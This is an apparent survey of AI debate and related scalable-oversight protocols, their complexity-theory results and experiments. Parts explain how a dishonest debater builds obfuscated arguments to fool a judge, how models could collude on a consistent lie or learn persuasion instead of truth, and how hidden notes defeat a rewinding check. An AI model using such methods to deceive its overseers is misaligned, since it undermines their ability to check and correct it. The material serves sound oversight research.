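# Whether AI debate elicits truth better than single-model critique and other oversight methods

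## What AI debate is and what it is compared with

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue about a question, and a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them won. A developer can use the verdict to check an answer or to train the models that argued. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is now one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the search for ways for a weaker supervisor to check or train a more capable AI system.

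### The problem

Supervising a model is easy when the supervisor can do the task. A person who can sort pictures can show a model how, and the model learns by imitation. Supervision is still manageable when the supervisor can only recognise success. For example, anyone can see whether a robot did a backflip, even though few people could steer its joints through one. Irving and colleagues had harder tasks in mind, where a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right because it is too hard to understand without help or its flaw is too subtle to notice.

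*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) considers an AI agent that receives a loose description of a research project in the quantitative social sciences, perhaps with some data sources, and carries out the analysis. There is no answer key, so a supervisor must either redo much of the work to check the result or take it on trust.

A supervisor's mistakes do more damage when the supervisor's judgments are used to reward a model during training. Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*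 (2026) divides the problem into two tasks: designing a training process that teaches a model something its supervisors cannot compute, and checking afterwards that the model learned it.

### The 2018 debate game

The simplest version of the game has five parts.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
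4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest a rule for judging debates: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees nothing further that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

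The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every point for and against the two places, which keeps the debate short. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Each debater makes the strongest challenge it knows at every turn, so the judge has to settle only the final point in dispute. In theory, this lets a limited judge decide far harder questions than it could by inspecting answers alone.

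The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder for a debater to lie than for its opponent to refute the lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since its opponent will expose anything else. Otherwise, training for debate is training in persuasion. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

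"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test of the method. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. Given six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a false digit in advance. The result is encouraging but is little evidence about arguments in ordinary language, because the programs could not misreport a pixel the way a debater can misstate a fact.

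The rules let the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In the digit experiment, however, the researchers assigned one program to lie to see whether honesty would win. The debaters' rewards must also be opposed. If both were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could agree on a consistent lie and both collect the reward, because the judge has no independent measure of honesty.

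Irving and colleagues proposed the game as a way to train models. After training, a user needs only the model's opening answer, so no debate has to take place. Many later studies run debates without training any of the participants and measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe their experiments as a proxy for debate training and add that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also measures judges' accuracy before and after a debate. Studies of training instead test whether the debaters' own answers improve. Accurate verdicts in debates between untrained models make such improvement more plausible but don't establish it, because training can reward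 a model for finding arguments that fool the judge.

### The methods compared, on one small function

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the average of any list of numbers, and returns zero if the list is empty. A model writes this:

```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The function adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are. It works on every non-empty list, but an empty list has length zero, so the program tries to divide by zero and stops with an error. The experimenters know the ground truth, that the function is incorrect, but the judge does not. In every method below, the judge reads the request and the code and must say whether the code is correct.

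| Method | What else the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Direct judgment | Nothing |
| Assigned consultancy | One argument for a side that the experimenter picked. For "correct": dividing the sum by the length is how one takes an average, and 2, 4 and 6 give 4. For "incorrect": an empty list makes the division fail. |
| Open consultancy | One argument, for whichever side the consultant prefers |
| Single-model critique | One comment on the code: an empty list has length zero, so the function stops with an error instead of returning zero |
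| Debate | The same comment, then the author's reply that an empty list has no average and an error is therefore proper, then the critic's answer that the request asks for zero |

In **direct judgment**, the judge decides without seeing an argument from any other model. Studies measure this in slightly different ways. Kenton and colleagues had the judge pick between two answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also showed the judge a stronger model's answer with no argument attached, which is closer to the averaging function case.

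In **consultancy**, one model, the consultant, argues for one answer to the judge, who can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. Their consultant had to defend the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one otherwise. It was allowed twice as much text as a debater, so that judges read equal amounts per round under both methods. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert sometimes tries to mislead the person rating it. This is hard on the judge. In the averaging example, a consultant told to defend the code can do so without saying anything false, and the judge will find the fault only by thinking to ask about empty lists.

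In open consultancy the consultant chooses which side to argue. Roger, who proposed the variant in *Open consultancy* (2024), argued that it is the fairer baseline and usually the better method. If true answers are easier to argue for, then training a consultant to be convincing will push it towards the truth, even if it is otherwise inclined to deceive. A commenter on the post disputed the premise, noting that one can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who reads only one may accept either. In debate the judge sees both arguments, and on this view comparing them is what helps the judge find the truth. The objection is a good one, but it counts more against relying on open consultancy than against using it as a baseline, because open consultancy is also close to how people already use AI. As *Human-LLM Deliberation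 as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

**Single-model critique** adds a model, the critic, that comments on an answer from another model, the proposer, before the judge decides. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to critique summaries of texts, with people as the judges. They reasoned that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. For example, a judge who would never have thought of an empty list can confirm in one step that its length is zero. Their critic had to name a flaw even when the answer was perfect, although the model also separately estimated whether the answer had any flaw. In some later set-ups, the critic may agree with the proposer.

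In full **debate**, two models argue before the judge, and one gains what the other loses. In the averaging example, the proposer's reply is weak, and the critic refutes it by quoting the request.

### What debate adds to a critique

Debate can differ from the simpler methods in three features, and a study may include any of them without the others.

A *second voice* is an argument from a participant other than the one defending the answer. Plain critique includes one, unlike consultancy. The same model can supply both voices. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both proposer and critic, with separate prompts, and neither role could read the other's reasoning.

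A *right of reply* lets one side answer the other with a rebuttal before the verdict. Its most obvious use is against a false critique. If the critic claimed that the averaging function fails on negative numbers, the proposer could point out that it returns 1 for −2 and 4, and the judge could check the arithmetic. But a proposer with a bad answer also gets another chance to persuade the judge, so the net effect is hard to predict.

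*Opposed rewards* mean that the critic gains when the proposer loses. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model voted eight times on each answer. The proposer's reward, *r*, was its share of the votes, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so six votes for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This gives the critic a reason to look for faults, but also a reason to invent them. The reward rule stayed the same when the critic's instructions changed. One prompt, "Honest Broker", told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered, while another told it to present the strongest case against the solution. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the models were not trained, so there were no rewards and only the instructions made them compete.

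Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) comes close to testing the features one at a time. The group first sent a proposal straight to the judge, then added a critique, then a rebuttal. At each stage it also varied how strongly the critic was optimized to win, by generating many critiques and favouring those that most lowered the judge's confidence in the proposal. A critic that only follows its prompt adds a second participant, while selecting its critiques for their effect on the judge approximates the effect of an opposed reward without any training.

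Researchers disagree about which combination of features counts as debate, so the features of each set-up are more informative than its name. Kenton and colleagues (2026) call the sequence of answer, critique and verdict "Debate-AB", and the version with a rebuttal "Debate-ABA". Elasky and colleagues present the same answer-critique-verdict sequence as an alternative to debate that uses fewer resources, but elsewhere in their paper they call it "openings-only debate". Saunders and colleagues call it critique.

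| Set-up | Second voice | Right of reply | Opposed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, critique | Yes | No | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, openings-only debate | Yes | No | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, proposer-critic debate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, Debate-AB | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, Debate-ABA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, debate | Yes | Yes | In the instructions only |
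| Irving and colleagues, debate game | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disagreement is partly about what is worth testing. In the proposer-critic debate of Elasky and colleagues, the critic chooses whether to agree with the proposer, and both sides can win. A commenter on their post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), replied that this was not adversarial debate but "a scaffolded grader", and that oversight research should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds of game in training. The commenter has a point about labels, because a positive result for a critic who is free to agree is evidence that adding a critic helps, but it doesn't show what happens when the critic's reward depends on the proposer losing.

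### Group discussion is a different method

"Debate" also refers to a technique with no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over two rounds, until they settle on a common answer. In later versions, a majority vote commonly decides the outcome. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, attribute most of the benefit of such discussions to the vote.

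In group discussion, three copies of a model would each write their own version of the averaging function. If two versions lacked a check for an empty list, the third copy might convince the others to add one, or it might remove its own check to match theirs. No copy is rewarded for exposing an error, and no weaker supervisor has to decide which copy to believe. Group discussion is meant to improve the answers of models of roughly equal ability, so its results are poor evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model.

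## What has been proved about the judge's workload

Researchers can compare oversight methods by running them and counting the judge's mistakes, or by proving how much work an idealised judge must do under each method. The proofs come from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In these proofs, the judge is an algorithm with little time, the debaters are more powerful, and the honest side plays as well as possible.

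### Which questions a judge can settle

The theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a school timetable without clashes may be hard to find, but anyone can check one quickly. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns is in PSPACE, because a program can try each line of play in turn and reuse the same memory. Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE.

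Irving and colleagues matched these classes to forms of supervision, with a polynomial-time algorithm standing in for the human judge.

| What the judge receives | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| The question alone | P |
| One written argument | NP |
| One argument and one reply from an opponent | The second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", a ladder of classes between NP and PSPACE |
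| An optimal debate whose length may grow with the question | PSPACE |

With one argument and one reply, Alice wins if she has an argument that survives every reply Bob could make. This models an answer followed by a critique from a critic who gains when the answer fails. In theory, the critique lets the judge decide harder questions than a single argument would, and each further turn lets the judge decide questions one level higher in the complexity hierarchy.

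This separation assumes that NP differs from PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. If the two classes were equal, every question a debate can settle would also have a short written proof, and the judge would not need the second debater. The intermediate steps depend on similar assumptions about the levels between NP and PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate lets a judge settle a large question with little work. Suppose Alice says that there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31. She must also give separate counts for the numbers below 64 and for the rest. These must add up to 32, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice splits that half again. After seven splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and test whether that last number is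 prime. Doubling the range adds only one more split. Bob has the harder job, because he has to know which half is wrong and may need to count the primes himself.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They argue that a weak judge need not limit a strong model.

### When human judgment is a black box

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge can also settle any question in PSPACE without a second debater, by questioning a single untrusted prover, provided that the judge can ask random questions and accept a small risk of error. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. It seems to make debate unnecessary, since a judge could settle the same questions by questioning one model, as in consultancy.

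The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "A and B" becomes A times B, and "not A" becomes 1 minus A. These formulas give the usual answers when A and B are 0 or 1, but the judge can also put in other numbers, such as 5. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who makes a false claim about a polynomial will almost certainly fail a check at a random point.

This requires the judge to evaluate the formula at values that have no meaning in the original question. Suppose part of the formula is a person's opinion on whether a contract clause is fair. The judge can ask the person about any clause, but no clause corresponds to the number 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations may consult an oracle, which is a source that answers questions without revealing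 how. Theorists say that a result relativises if it holds whatever oracle the participants consult.

The debate result does relativise. The debaters take turns as before, and the judge consults the person only when checking the final position. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) conclude that adding a second, competing prover restores what is lost when human judgment is treated as a black box. They also quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. That is a rule of thumb, since someone may yet find a useful description of human judgment that is less opaque than a black box. If one accepts it, there is a theoretical reason to prefer two opposed models to one model under questioning.

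### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 theory, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and an honest debater may need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. The judge does far less work than either debater.

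One example is a model that drafts a law or a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but having an expert read the whole document to produce one training label is too expensive. The formal analysis treats the task as a procedure with *T* steps, some of which require a human judgment. The debaters predict what a person would say at each of these steps. The judge asks actual people, and the theorems limit how often it does so.

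In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the procedure, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however large *T* is. The judge must be able to read selected parts of the transcript, which the paper allows and calls cross-examination. Without cross-examination, a protocol much like the prime-counting debate still needs only a constant number of human judgments. Alice states the position halfway through the procedure, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. In this protocol, the judge's other work grows with the memory the procedure uses.

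People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another protocol treats each human judgment as probabilistic. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Suppose Alice excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find such a flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

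Small errors in many predicted probabilities could add up to a different conclusion, so this protocol requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that changing the probabilities of the human answers by some amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most about *K* times as much. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

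A constant number of human answers can still be very large. The published protocol sets an accuracy of 1/(4*d*) for Alice's estimate, where *d* is 150*K*, and has the judge draw 192*d*² log 100 samples. With *K* equal to 1 and natural logarithms, that comes to about 20 million human answers to one disputed question, because the judge has to estimate a probability to within a fifth of a percentage point. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for small constants, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. But the theorem establishes only that the number does not grow with the length of the task, not that it is small enough to be practical.

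The results also cover a model that proposes its own solution and argues for it, as long as careful people could verify the whole argument given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) name this condition as a main limitation, because a powerful model might reach a correct answer by steps that no person could follow, however long they had. Unlike the 2018 proposal, theirs keeps the debate running after training, with no people involved. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

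### How many bits the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work more finely. It defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate combined, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. The debaters may write as much as they like, since only the bits the judge reads are counted.

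Their main bound uses circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and its size is the number of gates. If a circuit of size *s* solves the problem, the judge needs to read at most log(*s*) + 3 bits, where the logarithm is to base 2. The protocol that proves this is again cross-examination:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob accepts her values or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
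3. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log(*s*) bits.
4. The judge reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes three bits, and checks whether they fit together.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her gate values must be wrong, and an honest Bob can name that gate. If all her values are right, she will pass the check whichever gate Bob names. When a gate's inputs are part of the original question, the judge reads them from the question instead of relying on Alice.

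One example is the problem of deciding whether a string of 2^20 (1,048,576) bits has an odd number of ones, a property called the string's parity.

Suppose first that the judge reads one written argument that the number of ones is even, and accepts it without reading, say, the 500th bit. Flipping that bit makes the number of ones odd but changes neither the argument nor the bits the judge read, so the judge accepts again and is now wrong. A judge with one written argument must therefore read all 1,048,576 bits.

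Questioning a single model at random helps only a little. After one bit is flipped, the model can give the same answers as before, and the judge can detect the change only by reading that bit. If the judge may be wrong at most a third of the time in either direction, each bit must have at least a one-in-three chance of being read, so the judge must read at least about 350,000 bits on average.

In a debate about the parity of a 1,048,576-bit string, the judge reads about 23 bits. A gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ computes the parity of two bits, and 1,048,575 such gates compute the parity of the whole string. Naming one gate takes 20 bits, and checking it takes three more. If the circuit may use only AND, OR and NOT gates, it needs up to four times as many gates, and the total rises to about 25 bits.

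A four-bit example shows why Alice cannot hide a false claim. Suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the number of ones is odd, but Alice claims it is even. The first pair has parity 1 and the second has parity 0, so the final gate should output 1. To report a final value of 0 that is consistent with the gates below it, Alice must misreport the parity of one pair. If she reports 1 for the second pair, Bob names that gate, and the judge sees that its inputs are 1 and 1. The judge reads five bits in this debate, one more than the whole string contains, but debate reduces the judge's reading on longer strings.

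The comparison counts bits read rather than computing time, so it holds whether or not NP differs from PSPACE. A better-designed debate could not reduce the judge's reading by much. The verdict of a judge who reads *k* bits can depend on fewer than 2^*k* positions, and parity depends on every bit of the string, so the judge must read at least 21 bits. The paper proves that a judge who chooses at random what to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least log *n* − 3 bits for an input of *n* bits, which is 17 here.

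The same method extends to everything that debate can settle. After any debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide, Alice writes out each step of the judge's reasoning, and Bob names a step that he disputes. The judge then checks that one step instead of working through the whole debate. It follows that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits (at most some fixed multiple of log *n*) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string, which is the same for all inputs of a given length.

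Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) conclude that an input of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That is a little too strong, because the multiple of log *n* depends on the problem. If the judge's reasoning needs a circuit of size *n*³, the bound is about 63 queries, which is still tiny. Proving that any particular problem requires many more than 20 would be difficult. A proof that some problem in NP requires even log *n* + 6 queries would also show that it needs a circuit of at least 8*n* gates, and the best known bound of that kind, according to the paper, is about 5*n*.

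For a problem with a known circuit, Alice gives a fully worked answer, Bob critiques it once, and the judge decides. Alice never replies to Bob, so the protocol reduces the judge's work just by adding an opponent with opposed rewards. A rebuttal would add nothing, because Bob's objection points to a place that the judge can check. Real critiques are often less definite, so a rebuttal would be more useful.

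### Arguments that tolerate some errors

The judge of the parity debate reads 23 bits, while Bob has to examine about a million gates to find the wrong one. A computer can do this easily, but it is much harder if each gate stands for a claim that is difficult to assess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how natural attempts at recursive debate between computationally limited debaters run into obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the opponent cannot locate.

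*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a protocol in which Bob does not need to know where the flaw is. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and they repeat the process on it until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

In the paper's example of an AI agent doing social science, Alice wants to establish that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees that it is if most of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without assessing any papers first, and have about a one-in-four chance of hitting a false claim.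 If Alice says instead that 50 papers qualify, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob could be sure of finding it only by checking all 50. The protocol therefore lets him reject such a fragile argument without finding a mistake in it.

The protocol measures how fragile an argument is by its fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*. Each sub-claim gets a weight, such that every set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is *ρ*. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and *ρ* is about 4. With 50, each needs a weight of 1 and *ρ* is 50. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

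If the argument has *d* layers of sub-claims, Bob's chance of catching a false answer in one run is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With three layers, 99 sub-claims each and a *ρ* of 4, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. About 300 runs, each ending with one human judgment, therefore catch it with 99% probability.

The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same class of problems, guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions. The new paper also proves a matching lower bound. If human judgment is a black box, no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer than *ρ*^*d* queries, which is why the paper calls its protocol instance-optimal.

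The lower bound is consistent with the 23-bit result for parity, a function so fragile that any single error changes the answer, because the two results count different queries. Debate query complexity counts only what the judge reads and assumes that Bob already knows where the error is. The lower bound treats Bob and the judge as one checker and counts the queries of both. Much of debate's theoretical advantage therefore comes from the opponent's ability to find errors, and an opponent without that ability can help only with arguments that tolerate some mistakes.

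### Protocols with one model

A judge may not need a second debater if the argument tolerates mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may fail in practice. The proofs do require one debater to argue for the right answer, because the judge learns nothing from the debate if Alice and Bob both defend the same false claim.

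Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-model protocol can replace debate on every problem when human judgment is a black box. As in the parity example, the judge has to check every human answer if the result depends on all of them being right. Chen and colleagues, who cite this proof, therefore consider only computations they call robust, whose results stay the same when a small fraction *ε* of the human answers are wrong.

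In their most efficient protocol for such computations, the model lists every question it would have asked a person, with the answers. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the model from changing the list later. It then proves, without any human judgment, that the conclusion follows from the listed answers. Finally, the judge picks entries at random and asks a person those questions. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction *ε* of the answers must be wrong. If *ε* is 1%, checking 200 random entries would miss every wrong answer at most about 14% of the time, and more checks would lower that risk.

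Another of their protocols requires just one query, but only if the black box is a low-degree polynomial. This condition makes the arithmetic used to prove IP = PSPACE usable again. One can convert a database into that form, but nobody has shown how to convert human opinion.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which is possible only because the prover is software. The supervisor saves the model's state, asks for one entry on the list, then restores the saved state before asking for another. The model cannot adjust an answer to fit the earlier questions because it has no memory of them. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere the supervisor does not reset.

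Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations that query the image classifier from the 2018 digit experiment between 2^8 and 2^26 (about 67 million) times when run directly. The judge needed a median of about 76 queries, and the chance of accepting a false result was at most 2^−40. The judge was faster than direct computation only for computations of about seven million queries or more, and took one-eighth of the time at the largest size. The judge also had to process a description of the whole computation once beforehand. The experiment shows that the method runs as the theory predicts, but a digit classifier answers queries much more consistently than a person would.

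Avoiding cryptography also avoids the unproven assumptions that cryptographic proofs depend on. Guan and colleagues note that AI is bringing such assumptions under increasing scrutiny, and cite AI-discovered results directed against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

Whether one model can replace two depends largely on how many tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that many are or could be, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn is not worth much. One could also ask several people each question and take the majority answer. But their opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one of 1,000 passages is bad and ten people rate each passage, about five wrong answers out of 10,000 are enough to hide the defect, so *ε* is below 1 in 2,000 and the judge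 needs thousands of random checks. Asking more people about each passage does not change that proportion. In a debate, the judge needs to read only the bad passage if the opponent can find it. Debate therefore keeps its advantage on tasks where a single error matters, provided the opponent can find the error.

The two recent approaches to error-tolerant arguments also differ in what they require in advance. The protocols of Chen and colleagues require the full computation to be written down. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires the parties to agree only on how sub-claims combine. Alice can invent the sub-claims during the debate, which is closer to how people argue about open-ended research.

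### From bits to human attention

All the debate results assume that the honest side plays its winning strategy. A proof that such a strategy exists does not show that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* calls it "tempting" to infer from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models that solve such problems, but argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. The assumption is especially strong in the paper on debate query complexity, which gives debaters unlimited computing power. That paper leaves open whether its logarithmic bound holds when computing power is limited, and whether anything like it holds for debates between real language models.

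The proofs also assume a reliable judge. Occasional random slips do limited damage. A judge who misreads one bit in a hundred would read all 23 bits of the parity debate correctly about 79% of the time, but would almost certainly make a mistake in reading a million bits. Predictable mistakes are more serious because a debater in cross-examination chooses which step the judge will check, so a dishonest Bob can choose a kind of step that the judge reliably gets wrong. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. A judge who picks the steps at random gives the model less opportunity to exploit such errors, which counts in favour of the single-model protocols.

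Most importantly for the judge's workload, counting bits does not measure human effort. Each check in the parity debate takes a glance. In the caffeine review, whether a study has a clear methodological flaw is a single query, but answering it competently might take an afternoon. The rater would also need to see any earlier steps that the disputed step depends on. The theorem for doubly-efficient debate accounts for this extra reading by letting the judge's time grow with the length of a query, but it has no term for how hard the query is to answer.

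*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is an attempt to include that difficulty. Its judge is a person who questions one model, can make mistakes, and has a fixed limit on effort. The person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. For example, suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time and the person wrongly fails a true claim on 5% of checks. After five checks, a false claim has about a 3% chance of acceptance and a true one about 77%. After ten, the figures are about 0.1% and 60%.

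Dividing a review into small checks therefore helps only if each check is easy enough to make up for the added number of checks. In the paper's example, a person must verify the product of two matrices. Five small randomised checks meet the chosen error limits, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. The result depends on assumed values for how demanding each task is, and the paper's simulations involved no people.

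## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The judge in the parity debate needs to read so little because Bob finds the wrong gate. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that in debates between people, the debater in Bob's role often cannot find the error. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

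Barnes and Christiano's debaters argued over physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test but miss at least one easy physics question, so that the problems would be hard for them. The researchers first dealt with simpler tricks. For example, dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, so a new format made each side state explicit claims that the other could dispute. But the researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which they could construct for every physics question they studied.

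### How to build an obfuscated argument

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that Alice has made a mistake, but unless he can work out whether A is true, he can only guess which claim is wrong.

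Alice then defends each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements with even odds. She now has four claims, and still only one is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false, and she doesn't know which one either.

The physics arguments followed a looser version of this method. The dishonest debater looked for a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The sub-claim also had to sound like something an honest debater would say. After enough repetitions, the debater had either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

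### Why the honest side loses

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to 10%. To have a 95% chance, the judge must check 950 steps, nearly the whole argument.

The judge learns very little from successful checks. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw. After 100 steps pass, the probability that it is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%.

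Bob's testimony doesn't help much either. An honest Bob can say only that there is a mistake somewhere and that any given step is very probably fine, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. If the judge rules against Bob whenever he fails to name the flaw, the judge will accept obfuscated arguments, and ruling in his favour instead means rejecting long arguments that are sound.

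Honest arguments may not look different. Barnes and Christiano published two partly finished honest arguments for comparison, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

An expert may suspect that an argument is flawed without being able to find the flaw. One reader suggested that the honest debater should then start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. But the expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and a judge without that experience cannot check it.

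The evidence comes from people debating physics. Barnes and Christiano did not report how often obfuscated arguments won, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their work shows that a skilled debater can use this strategy, but not how often a model would discover it in training.

### What cross-examination fixes

In Barnes and Christiano's version of cross-examination, the system would save a copy of a debater each time it made a statement, and the opponent could question that copy later. The copy would not know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to. People cannot be copied, so in one version of the human experiments, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

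This works against ambiguity, because a debater who uses a word in one sense early on and in another sense later will probably contradict the copy. But an obfuscated argument may contain no such contradiction. Alice can commit to all 1,000 steps at the start and answer every question about them consistently. Bob could use her answers to expose the false step only if he knew which step to ask about.

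If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination in theory lets a judge settle every question in NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may use random numbers. So the debaters must be able to go through the whole argument. Doubly-efficient debate works within that limit by having Alice write the argument out in full.

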